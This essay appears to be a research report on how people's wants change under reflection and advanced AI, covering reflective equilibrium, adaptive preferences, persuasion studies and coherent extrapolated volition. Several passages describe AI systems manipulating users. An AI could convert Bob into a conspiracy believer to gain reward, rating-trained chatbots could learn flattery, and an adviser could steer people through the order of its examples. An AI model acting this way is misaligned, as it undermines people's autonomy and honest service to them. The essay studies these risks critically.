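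In the run described, the reasoner first adopts the rival principle, adds A as a separate principle, and rejects B. It then drops A as a principle because the theory is simpler without it. Finally, it stops accepting A at all, although nothing else it believes contradicts A. This preference for simplicity may be reasonable in ethics, but it is a doubtful way to find out what people want. If Ruth likes wasting a Sunday afternoon but has no principle that explains why, that is no reason for her to stop.

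In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten reasoners who considered cases one at a time. Each reasoner had a principle made up of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. When an intuition about a new case conflicted with the principle, the reasoner could change the typical case, change the limit, ignore the intuition, or come back to the case later.

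When the ten started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria. Even with the same principle and the same intuitions, they could reach different equilibria, because they could deal with a conflict in different ways. Having more intuitions made them diverge more, since it led to more conflicts. The groups stayed close together only when they had a lot else in common, including the order in which they considered the cases.

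Ruth's conclusion, too, could depend on the order in which she considers cases. If she thinks of an unpaid carer first, she may replace "jobs" with "being useful" and then treat her niece as an exception. If she thinks of her niece first, she may decide that dignity doesn't require doing anything, a view that already covers the carer.

The simulation may exaggerate these effects. Its reasoners never reconsider a case after classifying it, whereas Ruth could go back to the carer with her niece in mind. They also never talk to one another, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that reasoners who did would agree much sooner. On the other hand, the simulation guarantees that everyone reaches some equilibrium. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a comment on an online forum, points out that a real person might never reach one, because her conclusions could keep shifting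 as she revisited arguments.

### Could reflection just organise prejudice?

Brandt, who proposed cognitive psychotherapy, objected that reflective equilibrium gives us no reason to trust the judgements it starts from. A person's confidence in a belief doesn't show that the belief is credible, and making it consistent with her other beliefs may only produce a consistent fiction. An eighteenth-century landowner, for example, could hold the mutually supporting beliefs that his servants were born to serve, that they were happiest when busy, and that idleness would ruin them.

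Singer gave a reason to distrust certain judgements. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved long before anybody could kill by throwing a switch, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by pushing or by throwing a switch. Contempt for idle people could have a similar origin. Somebody who ate without helping was a threat to everyone else in a small group that was short of food, but wouldn't be in a world of abundance.

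Defenders of the method reply that its wide form can include arguments like Singer's. Ruth can learn where her contempt may have come from and then trust it less. Singer thinks this makes the method close to vacuous, because any criticism of it becomes one more thing to consider. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts much of this but points out that it rules out deciding, before reflection begins, that some judgements are beyond question or that others don't count.

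Scanlon's reply answers the charge of emptiness better than it answers the charge of prejudice. The landowner could have discovered his mistake by this method only if he had heard good arguments against his view, probably from servants who felt free to disagree with him, and had taken them seriously. Baumberger and Brun argue in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that equilibrium requires more than agreement among a person's beliefs. Some philosophers would give extra weight to the judgements she started with, so that she doesn't stray too far from them for the sake of a neat theory. That might stop her from talking herself into something absurd, but it wouldn't help the landowner, whose initial judgements were prejudiced.

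Consulting people in different positions would help more. For a study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, then revised their theory in response. Anyone reflecting on the value of work could talk to carers, retirees and people who have never had a job.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue that even a perfect application of reflective equilibrium can go wrong. Someone who starts out thinking we ought to kill people at random might still think so at the end. They also suggest that a good method should lead rational people to agree over time, which reflective equilibrium may not do if people start from different judgements. Scanlon replies that reaching equilibrium doesn't by itself show that a person's principles are justified. He says two people who disagree should go back to where they diverged and ask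 who made the better decision there. If neither can find a mistake, he thinks both views may be equally justified.

Disagreement is less of a problem when the question is what each person wants. If Ruth ends up valuing usefulness and her brother leisure, neither has to be wrong, though they would have a problem living under the same policy. It is more troubling if Ruth could have reached either conclusion, depending on what she happened to think about first. An AI adviser could then steer her by choosing the order of its examples, without telling her anything false.

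### What happens when people reflect

We need to know how often people change their answers without reflecting more before we credit reflection with a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. They analysed answers from 404 people, who took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks and saw six of the choices repeatedly. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

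Keswani and colleagues found that people who took longer to choose were slightly less consistent, even after adjusting for how difficult the choice was. Expertise may not help either. In a 2015 study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the order and framing of questions affected professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect.

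Some people in the kidney study relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they really thought, or they may have been tired of comparing patients 60 times a session. Keswani and colleagues say that we can't tell which from the choices alone. The study therefore doesn't show that people's judgement improved.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, give people more to reflect on. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies in Texas polled their customers this way. The average share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

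Random changes of mind can't explain a shift that large. If a fifth of the people on each side had switched at random, the share would have been 0.8 × 52% + 0.2 × 48%, or about 51%. People also tend to know more about the subject after a deliberative poll, which is some evidence that their later answers reflect better judgement. But the customers may also have gone along with their group, and telling a pollster that you would pay more doesn't commit you to paying it. We can't infer from the size of the change that their second answers were right.

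The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is an early attempt to use AI as a mediator. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, predicts how each member would rank them, and revises the winning draft after the members criticise it. Participants in Britain preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards.

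The experiment by Tessler and colleagues shows that people's judgements changed, but not whether they improved. The researchers trained their system to produce statements that groups would approve of, and it didn't check facts, so a false statement that everybody liked would have done well. Criticising a draft may have made some people think harder, but the increase in agreement isn't evidence that it did.

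In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used dialogue with one person at a time to teach an AI system what that person meant by "respectful". Participants watched a simulated agent gather apples in an area where each agent had its own orchard, and explained why its behaviour was or wasn't respectful. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour they were judging by and suggested others they might have overlooked. Participants could reconsider before the system finished learning from them.

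In a study of 21 people, the system then predicted each person's verdicts on new examples with 68% accuracy (on a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight), compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine other people judged what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. Accuracy was 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it, but a simple neural network given 30 of a person's answers reached 79%. So if the aim is only to predict someone's answers, asking for more of them may work better than encouraging reflection.

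Several people said that the examples and the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. They gave their verdicts after the dialogue, so the system may have predicted those verdicts better partly because it had helped to shape them. Blair and colleagues show that prediction improved and that some people's judgement changed, but they didn't test whether anyone's judgement had improved.

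Such a test is difficult for questions about respect or kidneys, because nobody can say what the right answer is. It would be easier with people's predictions of their own feelings, which can be checked later. Researchers could ask several hundred people who were about to retire how satisfied they expected to be in a year and what they thought they would miss. Half of them, chosen at random, would first spend a few hours in a reflective dialogue. If their predictions proved more accurate than the other half's, the dialogue would have taught them something about themselves. A woman who had learned that she would miss her colleagues but not her work might still retire, but she would know to make plans to see them.

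## What if the new world changes what people want?

A woman who expects to miss her colleagues can check a year after retiring whether she does. If she doesn't, she may have misjudged herself, or she may have changed during the year. If she changed, her forecast could still have accurately described what she wanted when she made it. People would live with advanced AI for much longer than a year, so they could come to want things that none of them wanted at the start, and be happy with their new wants. It isn't obvious whether their happiness would justify the change.

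### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some ripe grapes, so he says they are too green to eat. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), uses the fox to illustrate adaptive preferences. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

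La Fontaine asked whether the fox hadn't done better than to complain. Sometimes adapting is surely better. A runner who loses a leg may lose interest in running and take up chess, and nobody thinks he is fooling himself. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few writers would disregard adaptive preferences altogether. Elster himself approved of people knowingly shaping their wants to fit their limits, which he called character planning.

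It is hard to say how the runner differs from the fox. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that an adaptive preference results from covert influence, meaning that it has an explanation the person must be unaware of. The fox can't think "I call these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing that they are sour, whereas the runner can say why he took up chess and enjoy it just as much. Colburn also considers the suggestion that the runner adapts consciously and the fox doesn't. But most ordinary wants, such as wanting to sleep at night, also form without a conscious decision, and we don't distrust them for that.

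Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and the position of women. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India, was paid less than the men, and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's acceptance doesn't show that the arrangement was good for her. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes how people can feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant.

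But anyone can use this idea to ignore what people say. In 2002, Uma Narayan objected to the picture of women in traditional communities as dupes who have accepted their own oppression. She discussed women in Delhi who lived in seclusion and veiled themselves in public. They complained about the discomfort and the limits on their schooling, but they also valued the respect that veiling brought them. In her view, they had made a bargain and understood its drawbacks. In 2007, H. E. Baber made a similar point about Nussbaum's examples. A woman who doesn't protest about low pay may know that protesting wouldn't help, and she might take a better wage if one were offered. If so, her preferences never adapted, and her only problem was a lack of good options.

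Nussbaum has a partial defence, because she wants governments to give people options without requiring anyone to use them. Someone with plenty of food can still fast. Suspicion of Jayamma's acceptance would then be a reason to offer her equal pay, but not to overrule her about how to live. This seems the safest use of the idea, since an offer does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

### Work and idleness

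If people are attached to work partly because they have adapted to needing it, they could also become content without work by adapting to its absence. Someone who has never had a chance to be useful, and who lives on a public income she doesn't control, has good reason to decide that usefulness and control are overrated. Gulf citizens and dependent spouses already show that people can live comfortably without much power.

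So if we dismiss the views of the Americans who reject a world without work because they are used to working, we should also be ready to dismiss the views of their grandchildren who are content without work because they are used to that. In practice, people tend to raise this objection only against answers they dislike, with enthusiasts for automation applying it to people who want to work and sceptics to people who are happy not to.

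One way to check whether a preference is adaptive is to restore the missing option. If the fox eats the grapes once somebody brings him a ladder, his distaste was adaptive. A secure income gives workers the option to stop working, and most of the lottery winners who received one kept working. Their attachment to work was therefore probably more than a way of coping with the need for money, although a habit can outlast the need that produced it.

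The same check would be harder to run on people who were content to be idle. We would have to offer them work that somebody else depended on, and nobody could honestly make that offer if machines did everything better. It is easier to check whether people are content to be dependent. A government could give each citizen a share of the machines and a vote on how to run them, wait ten years, and see how many would give both back.

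### Choosing a life that changes the chooser

Even a person with every option open may be unable to compare them. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way. Some also change what a person cares about. Having a first child usually does both, as would becoming a vampire in Paul's thought experiment.

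Paul asks you to imagine that all your friends have become vampires. They say it is marvellous and that you can't understand it until you try it. You can't decide by imagining the life, because you don't know what it is like. You could rely on your friends, but they are judging as vampires, and you don't yet share a vampire's tastes. Sobel and Rosati doubted that an ideal adviser could compare every possible life, but Paul's difficulty arises for an ordinary person making a single decision.

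We often rely on other people's reports about things we haven't tried, and this works best when the experience doesn't change our standards. If ninety-five out of a hundred similar people are glad they had an operation, a patient has excellent reason to expect to be glad of it too. But if the operation makes patients easier to please, the ninety-five would be glad whether or not it had otherwise helped them. Their reports would help her predict how she would feel, but would be poor evidence about whether she should want to feel that way.

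Paul suggests basing the choice instead on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. A couple might decide to have children partly for that reason. It seems a respectable motive, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two unfamiliar lives, since you would discover something new in either.

### Weighing different selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats the problem as a kind of group decision among a person's past, present and future selves. Each self rates the options by its own standards, and the person combines the ratings, giving each self some weight.

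Suppose that Ruth can keep her active life or have a treatment that makes her permanently content with very little. She rates the active life 8 and engineered contentment 3. After the treatment she would rate the active life 5 and contentment 9. Let w be the weight on the present Ruth, which leaves 1 − w for the changed one. The totals are

active life: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

contentment: 3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

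Contentment scores higher when 9 − 6w is greater than 5 + 3w, or when w is below 4/9. If the two selves count equally, the active life scores 6.5 and contentment scores 6. But Ruth might set w at 0.2, reasoning that the changed self will be around for forty years, while she has been her present self for only about ten. Contentment then scores 7.8 and the active life 5.6.

We can't work out w from the four ratings, because they are consistent with any value of it. Ruth could give more weight to selves who resemble her, an idea that draws partly on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. The more a treatment changed her, the less the changed Ruth's approval would then count in its favor. She could also give weight to her past selves. If Ruth at twenty-five also preferred the active life by five points, contentment would win only if the younger and present Ruths together had less than 4/9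 of the weight.

The boundary of 4/9 assumes that both Ruths count under either option. If Ruth refuses the treatment, though, the changed Ruth will never exist, and it seems odd to consult her about a life she won't live. If we count only the selves who would exist under each option, the active life scores 8 and contentment scores 9 − 6w, so contentment wins only if w is below 1/6. The boundary also assumes that the two Ruths use the scale in the same way, and they may not. If the changed Ruth's four-point preference is really worth only two of the current Ruth's points, contentment wins when 5w is less than 2(1 − w), which means w is below 2/7.

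Pettigrew's proposal is still useful because it separates disagreements about how each self would feel from disagreements about how much each self matters. Better psychology could settle the first kind but not the second, and Ruth would probably weight her selves differently after the treatment than she would now.

### AI that changes the wants it serves

Ruth at least knows that she faces a choice, but an AI system could change what people want while trying to satisfy them, without anyone deciding that it should. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if people's wants depend on how a system operates, then satisfying their revealed preferences shapes those preferences instead of serving them.

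*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem. In the usual model, an AI system's actions move it through a series of states, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected total score. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ stands for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time. Each action affects the next θ as well as the next state of the world. Two versions of the same person can then score the same step differently, so the designers have to decide which version's score to use.

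In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and he doesn't want the AI to show them to him even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he always wants more. If the AI tries to satisfy what Bob wants at each moment, it loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one. Its total is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that looks at least that far ahead will turn him into a believer.

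The designers could tell the system to stick to Bob's original wants. It would then leave him alone, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they first asked him, it would keep him one and draw him back if he began to have doubts. Sticking to original wants can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example of Parfit's in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that stuck to young Derek's wants would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him for the rest of his life.

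Judging everything by the person's final wants is no safer, because the system can change those wants so that the person ends up approving. Carroll and colleagues think something like this may already happen when companies train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery.

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click may still serve clickbait, which erodes people's trust later. A system that plans further ahead has more opportunity to gain reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases with one possible, permanent change of wants. If the person's average reward after the change could be higher than anything achievable before it, a system that tries to please the person at each moment and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. By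 Ruth's ratings, such a system would choose contentment for her, because an endless run of 9s eventually outweighs any number of 8s and any initial loss from the treatment.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The most cautious lets a system act only if every version of the person that could arise would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Ruth's present self would veto the treatment, since she rates contentment 3 and the active life 8. But if she had already had the treatment, and its effects would last unless the system intervened, the changed Ruth would veto going back. The rule protects whatever is already in place, and in many cases it permits only inaction.

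Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story in an example while keeping the numbers can reverse our intuitions about it. Suppose Bob is a boy who hates the idea of reading, and the AI can teach him to love it. Most people would want it to go ahead, even if Bob still lost 100 points on the first day. So an AI would need some information about how one self turned into the other, as well as how much each self likes each outcome.

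### Judging how wants change

Several recent proposals offer ways to judge that process directly. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) would let an AI system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change her. It shouldn't put her immediate urges, goals and values in conflict. She should still endorse what happened when she looks back. Her wants shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone otherwise, and her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

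Engineered contentment would do well by some of these standards. Ruth would endorse it afterwards, she would want so little that her wants would rarely conflict, and she needn't believe anything false. The treatment would probably fail only because it changed her so much and left her less inclined to shape her own future. The verdict then depends on how much change the designers allow, which Kanwal and Tran leave open.

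They also have to say how her wants would have changed otherwise. A comparison with no intervention is reasonable for limiting manipulation, but Kanwal and Tran admit that it fails when existing wants result from discrimination or addiction. They suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor. That makes sense for a school, but if everybody had grown up with AI, nobody could say what people would have wanted without it.

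In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) worries that a system could become very good at satisfying wants it had helped to create. She proposes measuring value by what people and communities become durably able to do and be, instead of by satisfied preferences. On that view, the treatment would be bad for Ruth if it left her unable to take up a difficult project again, even if she was pleased with it. This avoids rewarding systems for lowering people's expectations. But somebody has to decide which abilities matter, and the people concerned may disagree, as Narayan's veiled women might.

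Edelman and colleagues look at the reasons for a change in values. Under one theory they draw on, a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it. If Ruth stopped competing with her brother because she noticed how the rivalry had hurt them both, her new attitude would correct an omission in the old one. If an implant removed the rivalry, it would correct nothing, though she might be just as glad to lose it. Keswani and colleagues likewise think that an AI system should give more weight to a person's later answers if she has been working out what she really thinks, but not if she is just being inconsistent. To do this, the system would have to know which of these had happened.

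### How persuasive is AI?

These concerns matter more if AI systems are good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

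Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved people's opinions about 13 points towards the proposal. Members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, 8.3. The debaters had voted on which issues to argue about, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. After practising against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI.

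The AI's main advantage was probably volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very poor at noticing when a partner was making things up.

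In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to canvassers who had raised money professionally increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a larger share of the original effect, between 36% and 42%, remained after one month.

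A view about a policy also differs from a want. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. Giving people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. So we can't infer from the 13 points that an AI could talk Ruth out of wanting to be useful.

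But nobody in these experiments spent years with the same AI system. Even if the effect of each conversation mostly fades, an assistant that someone consults every day could keep renewing it. It could also affect what that person wants without arguing for anything, through what it suggests first and what it makes easy. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions.

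### When is a change of wants legitimate?

Requiring people to agree to a change before it happens would rule out converting Bob, but it would also rule out many good changes. Suppose a man has despised his daughter's wife for years without meeting her. A flood forces the three of them to share a house for a week, and he becomes fond of her. He would never have agreed in advance to lose his contempt, but it seems perverse to call the change illegitimate for that reason. Prior agreement also doesn't always make a change legitimate, since the young Derek would have eagerly agreed to become a poet.

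We could instead ask whether people endorse the change afterwards, as the man surely would, but a case of Marilyn Friedman's that Colburn describes causes trouble for this test. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If she got rid of them, she would fully endorse the result, but Friedman thinks her reluctance may have been more truly her own than her wish to obey. An AI that helped her become obedient would pass the test, as would one that made Bob a happy conspiracy theorist.

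A ban on manipulation would explain what is wrong in Bob's case, and in any case where an AI wins an argument with invented facts, but people can also lose important wants without a manipulator. Imagine a fishing town where machines gradually take over the boats, then the workshops, then the council. Thirty years later the residents, like the fox with the grapes, no longer want a say in how the town runs because they can't get one. Nobody lied, hid anything or set out to change what they wanted. Colburn's idea of covert influence fits this case better than a ban on manipulation, since it doesn't require anyone to be doing the influencing.

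The last test is whether people can go back. Its appeal is that being able to go back limits the damage from mistakes in the other tests. There is also some evidence that people benefit from getting out. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. But a woman who learns to read can't choose to see print as meaningless again, and nobody thinks that makes her literacy illegitimate. The ability to go back is also of little use to people who no longer want to. Even if engineered contentment could be switched off, a thoroughly contented person would never do it.

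A trial with a fixed end would combine several of these tests. Ruth could agree to three months of contentment, after which the treatment would wear off. She would then spend another three months with her old wants back before deciding whether to have it permanently. Unlike Paul's would-be vampire, she would remember both lives when she chose. But at the end of the first three months, the contented Ruth may beg to stay as she is. If her doctors let the treatment wear off anyway, they would be giving the earlier Ruth's wishes more weight than the later Ruth's. They could say that the earlier Ruth had made the agreement and that nothing irreversible had happened yet. Those seem good reasons to side with her for a few months, but not necessarily for the rest of her life.

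No such trial is possible for people born into the new world. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whom Kanwal and Tran cite, argued that people's core values depend on the conditions of their early lives, and that societies' values change largely as younger generations replace older ones. If he is right, most of the change could happen without any individual's wants changing much. A girl who grew up where machines did all the work might never want a job, so she would have no earlier self to ask for consent and no earlier wants to go back to. She and her grandmother might each think the other was missing something.

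## Would people agree after reflection?

The girl and her grandmother might come to agree if they both knew everything relevant and had a few centuries to talk it over. Often they wouldn't need to agree, because the girl can spend her days at the beach while her grandmother looks for something that feels like a job. But some decisions have to cover both of them, such as what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of everyone alive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, as far as their wants would then agree.

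### Extrapolating what people want

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he were better informed or improved in some other way. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would do this for humanity as a whole, using models of people's minds.

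The AI would also predict what people would want if they could think faster and more clearly, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. In another example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to stop him hurting people. His real motive is that he hates Steve, but he believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition. He includes growing up together because people influence one another, so predicting what each person would become alone would be a mistake.

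CEV is in effect an ideal adviser theory for a whole species, so it also faces Carlsmith's problem that one person may have many ideal selves who disagree. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is high when a person could end up wanting several different things. Owen, for example, might lose interest in chess or become obsessed with it, depending on whom he met. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. It is short for Fred, who would agree at once that he wanted box B. It is medium if the person would need a long education before the result seemed obvious, and long if he would find the result incomprehensible.

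People's wishes cohere, in this sense, when many people would strongly want the same thing, with little spread or muddle, and few would strongly oppose it. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing such preferences against each other and admits that his measures are ad hoc.

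The AI would need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them out of one. Suppose there was an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have, but not to fill people's lives with it now. The same rule would presumably prevent the AI from giving everybody Mina's implant based on an argument nobody alive could follow.

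Where people's wishes differ, the AI would leave things alone. Yudkowsky's later restatement on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example in which nearly everyone wants to survive but people disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should protect their lives and let them choose their own pizza. Similarly, it might make sure that nobody goes hungry or has to accept a brain implant, and let Ruth decide whether to work.

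Yudkowsky has always been cautious about CEV. He wrote that part of the 2004 paper was out of date within two days and that he might abandon CEV entirely the following year. He accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely. He also thought that people shouldn't act on their guesses about what their friends would want after reflection. If a friend has heard an argument and still disagrees, they should accept that. The Arbital page adds that CEV is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at a superhuman AI, which should be given a more limited task.

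He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve or reject it. But even a very good future would contain something that horrified the judge, in the same way that many things in modern life would horrify someone from 1800. She might therefore reject a world better than ours, but she would be no safeguard if she ignored her reaction.

### Whose wants would count?

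Under CEV, every living person would count, and the programmers would count no more than anyone else. Yudkowsky reached this rule by asking what he would advise members of al-Qaeda to do if they were building such an AI and feared making a mistake. They wouldn't agree to consult only him, but they might agree to consult everybody, since they would expect better-informed people to see the truth of Islam. He thinks he should follow the same advice.

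The dead, animals and future generations get no direct say. The Arbital page argues that if it is right to consider animals, people will decide to once they have thought about it enough. It also argues that a small group that strongly opposes cruelty could prevail if hardly anyone else benefited from the cruelty. A reader of the page objects that "everyone now alive" is only one of many options, which include everyone who has ever lived and everyone who might live in future.

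This matters for the girl who grew up with machines that did all the work. If the extrapolation happened before she was born, her interests would count only as far as her grandmother's generation cared about them. That generation might care about her a great deal and still want her to grow up respecting hard work, even if she would never have missed that value without their influence.

Including everybody also means including people whose values might remain terrible after reflection. Yudkowsky concedes that most of humanity might, even after extrapolation, let anyone create conscious beings on a computer and torture them. Althaus says in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism might also persist. The Arbital page suggests rejecting the result if the people who built the AI would, after extrapolation, veto it. The AI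 would then start again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a small group a special say, which CEV was meant to avoid.

### What makes a person wiser?

Critics also object that CEV has no account of how people become wiser. More knowledge and faster thinking might help people pursue their goals without leading them to question whether those goals are worthwhile. For example, a man who has spent his life trying to please his neighbours could become extremely good at it, when we would hope that a wiser version of him would ask why he bothered. Making him more like the person he wishes he were may not help either, because he might wish he were more popular.

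The designers would have to decide what experiences to give the simulated man, and their mistakes could affect what he learned. If they believed that idleness ruins people, they might build a simulated world in which it does, and anyone who lived there for a thousand years would come to agree with them.

Yudkowsky replies that the search for wisdom has to start from people's present judgement, because there is nowhere else to start. We can ask what a person would mean by "wiser" if she knew more, then ask the better-informed version of her the same question, and so on. His reply explains where the process begins, but not why each step should improve on the last.

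### Reasons to expect agreement

People already have a lot in common. Almost everyone can feel pain, depended on adults as a child and likes to have friends. Many moral disagreements are also partly about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information could resolve their disagreement.

Yudkowsky adds that kind wishes combine more easily than hostile ones. If two peoples each want the other to suffer, their wishes cancel out, whereas the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. That seems right, but kind people can still disagree about what is good for someone. Pearce and his critics could all want the widower to have a good life and disagree about whether he should grieve.

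Past moral change is another reason to hope that people would agree. Many societies have abolished slavery and given women the vote, and the World Values Survey has found that countries tend to move towards secular values and self-expression as they grow richer. Advanced AI could also help people to reflect far longer than they can now. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. If he is right, people may disagree about ethics largely because it is too hard for them.

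### Why agreement might break down

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill find these reasons weaker than they seem. They ask whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it. Acting on it requires wanting to do good, whatever the good turns out to be, but many people want particular things that they believe are good. A woman who gives to a donkey sanctuary because she loves donkeys may not want to hear that her money would do more good elsewhere.

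People now agree that health and money are worth having partly because both are useful for almost anything else. With advanced technology, people could pursue what they want for its own sake much more directly, and their aims might then conflict. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support a new hospital today. But they might disagree about a life designed purely for pleasure, which could be constant bliss with hardly any desires left to satisfy.

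People have also done very little reflecting so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. Two walkers whose paths differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart after ten metres but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. The simulated reasoners who started from different principles drifted apart similarly. Real people could diverge further by altering their minds or choosing AI advisers with different outlooks.

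Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, when the American government was trying to stamp out polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups might feel freer to disagree if they feared their neighbours less or no longer needed to trade with them.

Past moral change is hard to interpret because we judge it by the values it produced. Even if it was progress, its causes might not last. Liberal values may have spread because liberal societies had stronger economies, an advantage they may lose when human labour has no economic value. Many oppressed groups also won their rights by protesting. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter every day can't protest, and neither could digital workers designed to be unable to complain.

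### Would people take the advice?

An AI adviser could correct factual mistakes and point out gaps in reasoning, but people might not want to hear the conclusions. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it. A man who owned a thousand factories might likewise ask his AI how to defend his property and never ask whether he should keep it. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a more sympathetic example: even if you suspected that after centuries of reflection you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

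Their main argument doesn't depend on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or wouldn't care once they had. If there aren't, nothing obvious would draw people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure mattered would still have to agree on which experiences were best, possibly including some no human has ever had, and shared human nature seems too vague to settle that.

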